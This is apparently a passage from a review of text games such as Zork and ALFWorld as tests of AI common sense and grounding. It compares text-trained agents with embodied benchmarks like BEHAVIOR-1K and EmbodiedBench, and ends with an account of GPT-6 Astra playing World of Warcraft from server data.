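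Another of Bender and Koller's examples is closer to a text game. They argue that a model trained on Java programs, without seeing what the programs do, can't learn to run one. However, they accept that tests pairing a program's inputs with its outputs would give the model some access to meaning. An agent that types *open jar* and reads the result gets similar evidence about what the command does. They also accept that language can be about a purely hypothetical world. By their account, then, an agent could learn something of what "jar" means in a game by playing it, without learning how the word relates to jars in kitchens.

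A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the others. If Bisk and colleagues are right that learners need bodies, Zork could still be a reasonable test for an agent that learned in a robot body. Someone who thinks a language model's word "jar" refers to jars can still agree with Shanahan and colleagues that a test of physical understanding should involve physical objects. Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text, so it doesn't directly apply to RL agents that learn by playing, or to chatbots also trained on images and human feedback.

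### Does thinking need senses?

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, replies to the argument that language models can't think because they have no senses. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything, and sees no good reason it couldn't do arithmetic. If it could also exchange text with people, it could learn about Barack Obama much as people do from newspaper articles. The name "Obama", as the thinker used it, would refer to the man because the people who wrote the text had a connection to him.

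Chalmers concedes that such a thinker could not fully grasp sensory concepts such as red, concepts of bodily action or, arguably, spatial concepts. It would also lack know-how, such as how to ride a bicycle, so it could know that lids usually turn anticlockwise without knowing how to open a jar. Chalmers doubts that the gap is huge, because researchers have adapted text-trained models to control bodies with only brief extra training. But a text game can't measure the gap, because the player types a command instead of performing the action.

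In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish five things that people call grounding, two of which are easy to confuse here. *Referential* grounding connects a word to the thing it is about, while *sensorimotor* grounding connects it to what a body perceives and does. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training on human feedback can give a model referential grounding, and that neither images nor a body is necessary or sufficient for it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) develops the related idea that people's use of words to refer to things leaves patterns in language that a model can learn.

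These replies to Bender and Koller mostly don't address the other two arguments. A model may be able to talk about jars without being able to find or open one. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that language models' words can be about the world, not that the models understand anything.

### How much physical knowledge does language carry?

*Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* points out that people blind from birth acquire much of the same knowledge as sighted people, which seems to contradict Aristotle's view that nobody can think without mental images. For instance, blind and sighted adults judge the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically, according to work by Bedny and colleagues described in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*.

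Finer details are harder to pick up without sight. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which blind and sighted participants agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted participants judged bears to be larger than cows.

Blind people still have physical experience of everyday objects, such as opening jars. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, researchers asked people to express words through silent gestures. Blind participants gestured less often than sighted ones for animals and for objects that people don't handle, but just as often for objects that people do handle. Chalmers notes that even Helen Keller could touch, smell and taste, and he knows of no one who has lacked every sense from birth. The evidence from blindness therefore shows that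 language and the remaining senses can make up for much of what sight provides, but not that language can replace all the senses together.

Studies of language models can get closer to that question. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how four models and thousands of people rated about 4,442 words. They checked whether a model agreed with a person less well than another person did. The table shows how often they found no evidence that it did:

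| Type of rating | Example for "flower" | GPT-4 | All four models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-sensorimotor | How exciting or calming is it? | 7 of 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Sensory | How much do you experience it by smelling? | 4 of 6 | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | How much do you experience it through actions of the torso? | 2 of 5 | 2 of 20 |

The models therefore had the most trouble with the knowledge that a text game omits. Models trained on images as well as text were closer to people on visual ratings, which suggests that the right kind of experience helps. However, all four models are now old.

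A language model may not need a body to match human ratings of words more closely. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, trained GPT-4o-mini on people's ratings of English words. They then compared the similarities between its ratings of other words with the similarities between people's ratings, and found that the correlation had risen from 0.19 to 0.72. Training only on Dutch ratings of the senses also raised the correlation for English ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35.

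This training gave the model no more experience of jars, so close agreement with human ratings can't prove bodily experience. When Wu and colleagues trained the model on questions and answers instead, its ratings barely improved. The training that did improve them may have partly taught the model how to produce ratings, rather than more about the things it was rating.

A model may also have knowledge that it doesn't use unless someone asks. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to list whatever came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". The models produced more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Across the words, no model's answers correlated with people's above 0.38, while the estimated correlation between two groups of people was about 0.97. When asked to rate words on named dimensions,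 such as how strongly a word relates to colour or touch, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level.

Abstract words convey little about jars, but text games have one advantage over questionnaires. A question about whether hot water loosens a lid already suggests the answer, while a player in a game has to think of using hot water.

Word ratings also don't test spatial reasoning, and text games give mixed evidence about it. GPT-5.1 did much worse than people who had a log when answering spatial questions about its own playthroughs, but Claude Opus 5 solved the puzzle of the rotating room. Both results concern maps of rooms and exits. Judging whether a hand will fit inside a jar takes a different kind of spatial reasoning, which most text games never require.

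### Planning without a body

A text game can be useful without including everything. Shridhar and colleagues give the example of someone helping a friend make dinner in an unfamiliar house. Before seeing the kitchen, and "without moving a muscle", the helper can plan to find an apple, wash it, find a knife and slice it. The plan relies on common sense about where people keep apples, what sinks are for and why washing should come before slicing.

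ALFWorld's text version tests planning separately from physical execution. A single command such as *clean* or *heat* stands for several movements in the 3D version, so an agent can put the steps in the right order without being able to carry out any of them in 3D.

People also often reason from descriptions, as when they follow a recipe or get directions over the phone. A human player of Zork has never seen the game's white house, but can imagine it from memories of other houses. A text game can test whether a player draws sensible conclusions from a description, but not whether the player does so by imagining the scene.

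### Two ways to misread a score

Suppose a designer writes a game about the stiff jar and makes hot water the only solution. One player tries to grip the lid with a towel, tap its edge and slide a knife under it. The game rejects all three commands, and the player runs out of turns. Another player knows nothing about jars but has a list of admissible commands. It tries them in order until it reaches *hold jar under hot tap*, and gets a higher score than the first player, who showed more common sense.

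Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, warn against both overstating and understating how similar AI systems are to people and animals. A high score in a text game can make the similarity seem greater than it is, and a low score can make it seem smaller.

Yao and colleagues' agent did almost as well in Zork I when codes replaced the words, and Chen and Chen's script won at ALFWorld without understanding language. So Gerrits goes too far, at least for agents that practise, in arguing that Zork leaves little room for tricks and "arguably demands genuine comprehension", such as knowing that a locked door needs a key. If a program can succeed without understanding the word "bowl", its success doesn't show that it could recognise or lift a bowl.

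Low scores also have several possible explanations. For example, the parser may reject a good idea because of its wording. Shridhar and colleagues found that their agent, BUTLER, tended to repeat a rejected command in the same words, so they made it try other phrasings after a failure. This changed its wording without adding to its knowledge of kitchens.

The puzzle may also have little to do with everyday life. A person in a real cave could look for differences between the passages or scratch a mark on the wall, but a player in Zork's maze can't. Nor can a player use common sense to predict that Zork's trap door will shut behind them.

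Gerrits takes the repeated mistakes in Zork as a sign that the models can't monitor their own thinking, but also mentions a less sweeping explanation: models make poor use of information in the middle of a long transcript. Researchers could narrow down the causes by having people play through the same interface, accepting any reasonable wording, and asking the model to explain what it is trying to do before the command goes to the parser.

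The following table shows how far a text-game result supports some common claims:

| Claim | Does the result support it? | Why, or under what conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent can win this game with this software and these aids | Yes | One win is enough, but only repeated runs show how often it wins |
| It can put the steps of a task in a workable order | Yes | It had no walkthrough and could not simply try every listed command |
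| It knows everyday facts, such as that heat loosens lids | In part | The game was new to it, and it had no chance to learn the fact from reward |
| It can keep track of things that are out of sight | In part | It had to infer where they were, though the game still named them |
| It understands what a container is | In part | It coped with new uses of containers that followed different rules |
| It could recognise a jar in a kitchen | No | The game supplied the word |
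| It could open the jar | No | The game supplied the movement |
| It acquired its common sense as people do | No | Different kinds of learning can lead to the same commands |
| Its words mean what a person's words mean | No | The answer depends on a theory of meaning, which a score can't settle |
| It lacks common sense, because it scored badly | No | The parser, the puzzle or a poor memory could also explain the score |

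## Does skill learned in text carry over to a simulated house?

Shridhar and colleagues built ALFWorld to test whether an agent can learn household tasks in a text game and then do them in a 3D house. In 2020, their text-trained agent completed some tasks in 3D rooms it had never seen. With perfect perception and navigation, it did better in such rooms than an agent trained in the 3D house, but without them it succeeded only 10% of the time. Agents that see images now succeed about 80% of the time, though several of the best never trained in the text game.

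### One house in two forms

The 3D half of ALFWorld comes from ALFRED, a set of household tasks in the AI2-THOR simulator. It has 120 rooms, 30 each of kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. ALFWorld describes each scene as a list of facts in the planning language PDDL, for example that the apple is on the countertop and the fridge is closed. TextWorld's engine then builds a text game from these facts.

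Suppose the task is to put a washed apple in the fridge. The text game begins by listing the furniture but not what is on or in it, so the player may have to search several places. Once the player tries the right countertop, the two versions go roughly like this:

| Text command | Text game's reply | What the agent does in 3D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *go to countertop 1* | There is an apple on it | Steps forward and turns until it reaches the counter |
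| *take apple 1 from countertop 1* | The player has the apple | Marks the apple's pixels in the image and picks it up |
| *go to sinkbasin 1* | The sink is empty | Steps and turns again |
| *clean apple 1 with sinkbasin 1* | The apple is clean | Puts the apple in the sink, turns the tap on and off, and picks the apple up |
| *go to fridge 1* | The fridge is closed | Steps and turns again |
| *open fridge 1* | The fridge is open | Marks the fridge's pixels and opens it |
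| *put apple 1 in/on fridge 1* | The player has won | Puts the apple in a space where it fits |

### The three parts of BUTLER

Shridhar and colleagues' agent, BUTLER, has separate parts for choosing commands, seeing and moving.

The *text policy* reads the goal, the opening list of furniture and recent observations, then writes a command one token at a time. After RL failed, Shridhar and colleagues trained the policy to imitate a rule-based expert in the text games. The expert makes all the moves at first, but by the end the policy makes almost all of them. Throughout training, the expert supplies the correct command at every step, so the policy also learns what to do after its own mistakes.

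In the 3D house, an *object detector* replaces the game's written descriptions. It recognises 73 types of object in the camera image and puts their names into a sentence like those in the text game. Shridhar and colleagues trained it separately on 50,000 labelled images from the training scenes.

The *controller* converts *go to fridge 1* into steps and turns, and *take apple 1* into a pick-up action aimed at the apple's pixels. It has a ready-made map that shows where each piece of furniture is and where to stand to use it, so BUTLER has to search for the apple but never for the fridge. Shridhar and colleagues acknowledge that the map is a strong assumption.

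### How much skill survived the move

The tests used 140 tasks in *seen* rooms, which the agent knew from training but with objects in new places, and 134 in *unseen* rooms. These are the success rates of agents trained on all six types of task:

| Where the agent played | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text game | 40% | 35% |
| 3D, with perfect perception and navigation | 37% | 26% |
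| 3D, with BUTLER's detector and controller | 19% | 10% |

Shridhar and colleagues trained eight copies of the agent and used the one that did best in text, so a typical copy would probably score lower.

In the middle row, the agent gets a correct list of visible objects and teleports wherever it wants to go. Compared with this row, imperfect perception and control in the last row lowered performance by 18 percentage points in seen rooms and 16 in unseen ones.

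Scores drop from the first row to the second by 3 points in seen rooms and 9 in unseen ones, most likely because the text omits some physical constraints. For example, the text game may let a player put a large pot in a microwave that is too small for it. Shridhar and colleagues also attribute this drop to missed objects and collisions, but these can't explain it, because the agent in the second row has perfect perception and teleports.

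Results for agents trained on a single type of task suggest that the move from text to a physical world is a bigger obstacle than imperfect perception and control, although the results above point the other way. Averaged over the six types, these agents succeeded in unseen rooms 67% of the time in text, 33% in 3D with perfect perception and navigation, and 15% in 3D with BUTLER's own detector and controller. The move to 3D therefore lowered their success rate about twice as much as imperfect perception and control did. The agent trained to cool objects fell from 91% to 27% even with perfect perception. The agent trained on all six types may have lost less because it already failed most tasks in text.

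Some of the loss would affect any agent, because correct plans can fail in 3D for physical reasons. The rule-based expert also succeeded less often there than in text.

Practice in the text game mattered as well. An identical policy that learned only from recordings of the expert succeeded in 3D 6% of the time in seen rooms and 5% in unseen ones. BUTLER also depended on familiar wording. When people wrote the goals in their own words, using verbs such as "rinse" and "chill", its success rate fell to 8% in seen rooms and 3% in unseen ones.

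### Training in text or in 3D

An agent that trains in 3D meets the physical obstacles from the start, so one might expect it to do better there. Shridhar and colleagues compared three ways of training the same policy, each for 50,000 episodes. They tested all three in 3D with perfect perception and navigation:

| Training | Seen rooms | Unseen rooms | Training episodes per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
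| Text only | 27.1% | 34.3% | 6.1 |
| 3D only | 33.6% | 23.1% | 0.9 |
| Mixed, 75% text and 25% 3D | 21.4% | 23.1% | 0.7 |

Text training took a little over two hours, compared with about fifteen for 3D training. The text-trained agent generalised better to unseen rooms but did worse in seen ones. Across both sets, it completed about 84 of the 274 tasks, and the 3D-trained agent completed about 78. Training on a mix of the two gave the worst results in seen rooms and did no better than 3D training in unseen ones.

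Shridhar and colleagues suggest that the text game lets an agent concentrate on learning the task, without failed actions or an expert's mistakes. That is plausible, but the policy trained in 3D also read descriptions of what was in front of it, so the experiment compared a simplified world with a more realistic one, not text with images.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain, because each success rate is the highest the agent reached on that set of tasks. In the earlier test, where the agent was chosen by its results in text, the success rate in unseen rooms after text training was 26% under the same conditions, not 34.3%.

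Shridhar and colleagues tested agents that worked from images. They kept BUTLER's controller but replaced the written descriptions with the output of an image network. With ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, the agent succeeded 10.0% of the time in seen rooms and 6.0% in unseen ones. With the internal features of BUTLER's detector, it succeeded 11.4% and 4.5% of the time. BUTLER itself succeeded 18.8% and 10.1% of the time.

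The comparison with the agent that used the detector's features is more useful, because both agents had the same detector. Turning its output into a list of named objects seems to have helped, although the difference in unseen rooms was only seven or eight tasks. An agent that received neither images nor text completed no tasks, so memorising a sequence of actions was not enough.

### ALFWorld without the house

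Many papers on language models now use only the text version of ALFWorld. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (2025) and *State2State* (2026) train agents in it. *CAST* (2026) uses it to test whether skills learned in three other games carry over to household tasks. *CAST* also lists the admissible commands at every turn. Shridhar and colleagues' first agents failed completely in 3D with the same aid.

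Researchers who use the images usually keep the text commands. The model sees a picture and replies with a command such as *go to cabinet 1*, and the software carries out the movement, so these experiments test perception but not control. They may not test perception either if the model can read the answer in the written description that ALFWorld can supply with each picture. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) removes the description for this reason.

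A model can do much worse when it sees a room than when it reads a description of one. In *RoboAgent*, Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026) report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, succeeded 83.6% of the time in unseen rooms when it read descriptions, but 24.0% when it saw images. Their own agent, which is much smaller but trained for household tasks, reached 77.6% with images.

### Learning from a teacher that reads

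An agent that sees images can also learn from a teacher that works in text. In *Embodied Multi-Modal Agent trained by an LLM from a Parallel TextWorld* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), the teacher was a language model playing in the text version, while the agent, EMMA, saw the same scenes as images. At each step, the teacher read a description of EMMA's situation and proposed a command, and EMMA learned to prefer that command to its own. EMMA reached 82% in unseen rooms without further help from the teacher, compared with 22% for InstructBLIP, the image model it was built on.

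By 2026, agents trained without the text version had almost caught up. *VIPER* (Aissi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) used one model to describe each image in words and a language model to choose the command, much as in BUTLER but with no text game. *PRISM* (Aissi, Grislain and colleagues, 2026) added a conversation between the two models, in which the language model generates questions about details that matter for the task, then writes a new description before it acts. PRISM succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 75% for VIPER, 82% for EMMA and 86% for EMAC+, a newer agent that also learned from the text version.

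The remaining advantage of 2 to 6 points may have little to do with text itself, because the agents use different models and the text version includes facts that the images don't show, such as the state of objects out of view.

*PRISM* also suggests that putting a scene into words may not be enough to help. An agent that described each image before choosing a command succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 69% for a single model that went straight from image to command. Adding the questions raised the describing agent's success rate to 77%, before any RL. Telling the describing model about the goal made things worse, because it began to report objects that weren't there.

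Some of the language model's questions were sensible but didn't suit the benchmark. For heating tasks, it generated questions about an oven or a stove, but ALFWorld requires a microwave. Questions written specifically for ALFWorld raised the average by 2 points, all of it from the heating and cooling tasks.

### Does the advantage of text hold?

None of these newer experiments repeats the 2020 comparison, which trained the same agent once in text and once in 3D, then tested both versions in 3D. They give evidence on related questions, but they can't confirm that text training prepares an agent for unseen rooms better than 3D training does.

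Planning skill can also carry over in the opposite direction, from images to text. Xu and colleagues adapted their image-trained agent to read ALFWorld's descriptions without further training, and it succeeded 94.0% of the time in unseen rooms, more often than any text agent in their comparison. However, the agent's planner had always worked from written reports produced by its vision components, so the switch to text was a smaller change than it sounds.

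Text is also still easier to learn from. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, built text and image versions of the same set of tasks, with the same rules and goals. They trained models either on one environment at a time or on all of them together:

| Form of the tasks | Average score, one environment at a time | Average score, all together |
| --- | --- | --- |
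| Text | 70.4 | 69.5 |
| Images | 48.4 | 43.2 |

Models trained on images scored much lower, and their scores also dropped more when they had to learn several environments together. Zhu and colleagues examined 200 failures of an image model and found that the two main causes were misreading the image and misunderstanding how the environment works. A model given a text description has no image to misread, but it may still misunderstand the environment.

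Zhu and colleagues then gave their model written help, such as descriptions and rules, along with the images, and gradually withdrew the text. In multi-turn tasks, this raised the average score from 25.4 to 33.1 in the training environments and from 12.2 to 15.3 in new ones. *Gym-V* (2026) similarly reports faster or better learning in four environments when images come with captions, though it does not withdraw the captions.

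The success of gradual withdrawal makes the poor result of mixed training in 2020 less discouraging. The agent in that experiment switched between text and 3D throughout instead of moving steadily from the easier world to the harder one. This may explain the poor result, but the agents and tasks differ too much to be sure.

Agents can learn some things from images that they could not learn from any text game. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) describes training vision-language models with RL in four environments. The models completed more tasks, and their accuracy on questions about what the environments looked like rose by up to about 11 points.

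Recent robotics research has mostly not used text games. *VIA* (2026) gives general-purpose models tools for controlling a robot, and even the smaller models succeed at around 40% of simulated handling tasks without training on those tasks. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) instead trains a model with RL in a robot simulator, raising its success rate from 1.6% to 74.4%. Some of that skill carries over to a different robot and to the real world.

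Like ALFWorld, the robot system in *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) gives the agent the same commands in the easier world and the harder one, in this case a simulation and real hardware. The model therefore has to cope with new images and physics, but not a new set of actions. However, its simulation already includes objects with weight and shape, which ALFWorld's text games leave out.

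## How do text games compare with embodied benchmarks?

ALFWorld's text game doesn't model whether a pot fits in a microwave, and its 3D version lets an agent pick up the pot in a single action. Both leave out most of what a robot has to do in a real kitchen. Other *embodied benchmarks*, tests in which an agent perceives a real or simulated space and acts in it through a body, include much more of that work.

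The table below compares TextWorld and Jericho with three embodied benchmarks. ALFRED is the set of simulated tasks on which ALFWorld is based. BEHAVIOR-1K has 1,000 household activities in a simulator that also models liquids and soft objects. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) reports a survey in which 1,461 people rated activities from 1 to 10 by how much they wanted a robot to do them. The table's BEHAVIOR figures are for the 100 tasks in its 2026 contest. He, Ye and colleagues describe the contest and their second-placed entry in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026).

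*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) presents a robot system called A²-MEAS. In the real-robot test, the system's movement controller attempted 12 tabletop tasks in five household settings, with 20 attempts at each task.

| | TextWorld | Jericho | ALFRED | BEHAVIOR-1K | Real robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the agent observes | Generated text | A human author's text | Images from its own viewpoint | Colour and depth images from three cameras, and its own joint positions | Camera images and joint positions |
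| One action | A typed command | A typed command | A step, a turn, or an operation such as *open* | 23 numbers that control the base, torso, arms and grippers | A small movement of the arm and gripper |
| Steps per task | 7 to 44 in the cooking games | 17 to more than 500 | Dozens | About 10,500 in a human demonstration | Continuous movement, about four minutes for making coffee |
| Source of hidden state | Unvisited rooms, closed containers, unstated properties | The same, and the rules of each puzzle | Closed containers, and anything outside the camera's view | The same, and objects that block the view | The same, with sensor noise and uncertain contact |
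| Physical detail | Facts such as "open" | Whatever the author wrote | Size and position, but no real grasping | Liquids, soft objects, moving parts, grasping | All of it |
| Cost | 300 steps per second | 1 step per second with the list of admissible commands | 30 steps per second | About 1,275 hours for 1,000 attempts run one at a time | 240 physical attempts to test one controller |
| Scoring | Winning, or points along the way | The game's own points | Full success, and share of conditions met | Full success, and share of subgoals met | Share of attempts that succeed |

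By these figures, an attempt at a BEHAVIOR task takes about 77 minutes of computing, while a person controlling the robot finishes in about six. A²-MEAS cut the total to 18 hours by running many attempts in parallel on eight graphics processors. The Robot Learning Collective, the independent team that won the first contest in 2025, needed weeks to train and several days to run a full evaluation. With only 20 attempts at a task on a real robot, one extra success raises the score by five points, so small differences between controllers' scores mean little.

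ALFRED and BEHAVIOR-1K give partial credit, as many text games do. In an example from Shridhar and colleagues, the task of putting a hot potato on a countertop has three conditions, and an agent that delivers a cold potato meets one of them.

### One command and hundreds of movements

The demonstrations for the 2026 contest last 352 seconds on average, at 30 steps per second. If a text version of a chore of average length took 20 commands, each would stand for about 500 steps.

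He, Ye and colleagues' controller plans 32 of those steps at a time, which is about two seconds of movement at 15 steps per second. A task as long as the average demonstration would still take about 165 plans if the robot carried out each one in full, and an error in one plan changes where the next one starts.

A text command also leaves out how a robot corrects a movement. One test of A²-MEAS was making pour-over coffee, which includes placing a filter in a cup. If one edge of the filter's support ring slips below the rim, pushing down may wedge it, so the robot has to lift the ring, line it up again and lower it. When the controller failed at one of two filter steps and simply tried again, it recovered in 14 of 100 cases at the first step and 8 of 100 at the second. With an added component that used recent history, it recovered in 94 and 82. The robot was attempting the right step in both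 conditions, so a text game with the command *put filter in cup* would not have shown the difference.

"Partial observability" covers different problems in text games and embodied benchmarks. A text-game agent mostly lacks information because it hasn't entered a room or opened a container. A robot facing the right shelf may still fail to see an apple because its camera view is narrow, the image is noisy or a milk carton is in the way.

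Even a full view of an object can leave out important information. For example, seeing a cup between a gripper's fingers doesn't show that the grip is secure. A²-MEAS therefore also checks whether the object moves with the hand. It distinguishes "no" from "unknown", and if something blocks its view, it looks again before deciding.

Embodied tasks share some of the difficulty of text games. Like a player looking at TextWorld's locked blue chest, a robot can have similar views at different stages of a chore and need to act differently, as He, Ye and colleagues report. They gave their controller three images covering the last two seconds and an estimate of how far through the task it was, which is much less history than the full transcript a language model can keep in a text game. This can work because the contest provides 200 demonstrations of every task, from which the system learns roughly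 when each step happens.

### EmbodiedBench

*EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) has 1,128 tasks in four simulated environments, and the size of an action varies from one environment to another. The paper tests 19 models that accept images, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini and open models such as Llama and Qwen.

EB-ALFRED and EB-Habitat are household environments with high-level actions such as "find an apple". In EB-Navigation, the model has to reach an object using small steps, turns and camera tilts. In EB-Manipulation, it controls a robot arm with seven numbers, three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. To make this easier, the software limits each position number to 100 values and each rotation number to 120, marks objects with boxes and supplies their estimated positions.

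Yang, Chen and colleagues also ran GPT-4o without images:

| Environment | Best model | GPT-4o with images | GPT-4o without images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EB-ALFRED | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 64.0% | 56.3% | 58.0% |
| EB-Habitat | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 68.0% | 59.0% | 56.0% |
| EB-Navigation | GPT-4o, 57.7% | 57.7% | 17.4% |
| EB-Manipulation | GPT-4o, 28.9% | 28.9% | 16.2% |

The best models completed about two-thirds of the household tasks but less than a third of the manipulation tasks. Images made almost no difference to GPT-4o in the household environments, because the action "find an apple" includes the searching, seeing and walking, and the simulator explains in words why an action failed. This makes the household tasks close to a text game with illustrations. On the basic EB-ALFRED tasks, removing the written feedback lowered GPT-4o's success by about 10%, while removing the images lowered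 it from 64% to 62%.

GPT-4o could also complete some manipulation tasks without images, probably because the text included the objects' positions. Its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, did slightly better without images in every environment except navigation.

One set of tasks tests common sense by describing objects indirectly, such as calling a refrigerator "a receptacle that can keep food fresh for several days". On these tasks in EB-ALFRED, GPT-4o succeeded 64% of the time without images and 54% with them. A text game could test this kind of knowledge just as well. Indirect descriptions can still be hard. In EB-Habitat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 96% of the basic tasks, 68% of those that needed common sense and 58% of those that needed long sequences of actions.

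These models are now old. In *RoboFoundry* (2026), GPT-6 Astra reached 77.0% on the navigation tasks, about 19 points above GPT-4o. Long tasks were still its weakest type, at 60.0%.

### The BEHAVIOR contests

BEHAVIOR's tasks require a robot to move between rooms, handle objects and control its whole body. According to BEHAVIOR's *Past Events*, the first contest had 50 tasks and 10,000 demonstrations that people recorded by remote control. BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* ranks teams by *Q-score*, the share of a task's subgoals that the robot completes. Five of the 18 entries never completed a whole task.

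The 2026 contest had 100 tasks in seven houses, compared with three houses the year before. The time limit fell from twice the average human time to one and a half times. Scores rose sharply all the same:

| System | Tasks | Full success | Q-score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot Learning Collective, 2025 winner | 50, hidden test | 12.4% | 0.260 |
| He, Ye and colleagues, 2026 second place | 100, hidden test | 41.2% | 0.615 |
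| A²-MEAS, 2026 | 100, public test | 45.4% | 0.641 |
| GPT-6 Astra with prepared notes, 2026 | 100, one attempt each | 37% | — |

The two contests are not directly comparable. The demonstrations were somewhat shorter in 2026, so the new tasks may have been easier in that respect. A²-MEAS ran on the public versions of the tasks, which its developers could use while building it, so its four-point lead over the second-placed entry may not mean it is better. It completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once, so its main weakness seems to be reliability.

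Robots also now complete more of the tasks they fail. If a full success counts as a Q-score of 1, failed attempts in He, Ye and colleagues' test completed about 35% of their subgoals on average, compared with about 16% for the 2025 winner.

None of this is strong evidence of common sense. He, Ye and colleagues trained their controller on 200 demonstrations of each task in the contest and specified which task it was doing. The hidden test contains new versions of those tasks but no new kinds of chore. A robot can therefore learn from the demonstrations where people put things, much as Chen and Chen's script did from ALFWorld's training games.

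The GPT-6 Astra result comes from a separate project by SenseNova and colleagues, which He, Ye and colleagues describe. The model worked from notes based on the demonstrations, and its weights were not trained on the tasks. Preparing and running it took more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task on average. With one attempt at each task, its 37% score has a margin of error of more than nine percentage points, so the model may have been about as good as the specialised systems.

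General-purpose models can now control many different robots, although *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) finds that success depends heavily on the task. GPT-6-Astra did worse when it had to set joint angles directly than when it could specify where the hand should go. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026), summarising several evaluations, reports that the model understands tasks and corrects some of its own errors. It struggles with precise handling, fast-changing situations and using two arms together, all of which a text command leaves out.

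These figures will probably be out of date soon. In *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?*, Yang, Goh and colleagues (2026) rate robot controllers and benchmark tasks on a single scale, where a controller has an even chance of completing a task with the same rating. They estimate that robot controllers have improved about ten times faster since June 2026, and that new benchmarks now saturate within months.

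### Changing only what the model sees

A lower score in BEHAVIOR than in TextWorld could have many causes, because the tasks, actions and agents all differ. To measure how much perception contributes to the gap, researchers have to keep the task the same and change only the input. They have done this in several ways, which answer different questions.

Removing images from a benchmark measures how much a model relies on them. Without images, GPT-4o's score fell by 40 points from 57.7 in EB-Navigation but barely changed in EB-ALFRED. A small change might mean that the model can't see at all, so images never helped it, or that it sees perfectly but didn't need them.

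Several models played worse on BALROG, a collection of games that includes TextWorld, the survival game Crafter and NetHack, when they received a picture of the game as well as a text description. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, the text describes each situation in sentences such as "You see a key 1 step to the right and 2 steps forward." Since the models still had this text, missing information can't explain the drop in performance. The result suggests that the pictures distracted them, but it doesn't show how well they would have played from pictures alone.

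Giving an agent perfect perception comes closest to measuring how much difficulty perception causes. The ALFWorld test of the BUTLER agent did this, but it also gave the agent perfect movement, so it can't separate the effects of perception and movement.

*lmgame-Bench* (Hu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) helps models play video games through modules for perception, memory and reasoning, which researchers can switch on and off separately. The paper tested 13 models on six games, including platform games, puzzles and a story-based game. It found weaknesses in reading the state of the game from the screen, but also in reflecting on mistakes, reasoning about space and time, and using a long context. A model with a perfect description of the screen would therefore still have the other weaknesses.

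Yang, Chen and colleagues give the most specific breakdown, sorting 110 of GPT-4o's failures by cause. Perception accounted for 4% of the failures in EB-ALFRED and 33% in EB-Manipulation. The 33% may be too low, since they classified inaccurate gripper positions as planning errors, and a model may choose a bad position because it misjudges where the object is. On the basic manipulation tasks, removing the boxes that mark objects in the images lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 39.6% to 27.1%, with the scenes and tasks unchanged.

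### World of Warcraft without the screen

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra cleared the orc starting area in World of Warcraft, an online game set in a large 3D world, in 40 minutes without dying. Downing (2026) reports in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* that the model played on a private server and worked from the server's network traffic and database files rather than images of the game.

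A fuller account by 克雷西 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村*, explains how. The developer gave the model a single prompt and an open-source framework called agent-wow, which contains no instructions for fighting, finding a route or doing quests. The model then built what it needed:

1. **Perception.** It subscribed to 28 types of server message and wrote a program that combined them into a constantly updated record of the world. Where a human player sees a boar running towards them, the model received the boar's coordinates, direction, speed and health.
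2. **Knowledge of the quests.** It read the server's database, which lists what each quest requires, which quest comes first and where the characters and monsters appear.
3. **Navigation.** It wrote another program that loaded the game's map of walkable ground and turned a start and a destination into a list of points to walk through.

The model sold junk, switched to better weapons and learned new skills before entering the final cave. It also collected both of the cave's quests first so that it needed only one trip, although none of this advice was in the prompt.

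The case shows that turning the world into text and numbers, as the model itself did here, can remove much of a spatial task. The server had already divided the world into objects, identified them and measured their positions, so finding a way round a hill became a calculation on a map. The model still had to decide what to do and build working software to do it, which is impressive, but it didn't have to recognise a boar or judge how far away it was.

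The model also had more information than an ordinary player. The database listed the locations of things the model had never encountered, which removed most of the partial observability before the first fight. A text game describes only the room the player is in. The developer compares having the database to spending hours reading online guides.

A description of the world can also be wrong. In several places, the map of walkable ground was missing a wall, so the model walked straight through. This gave it a shortcut in the game, but a robot with the same error in its map would hit the wall. A real kitchen also has no server that reports where everything is.

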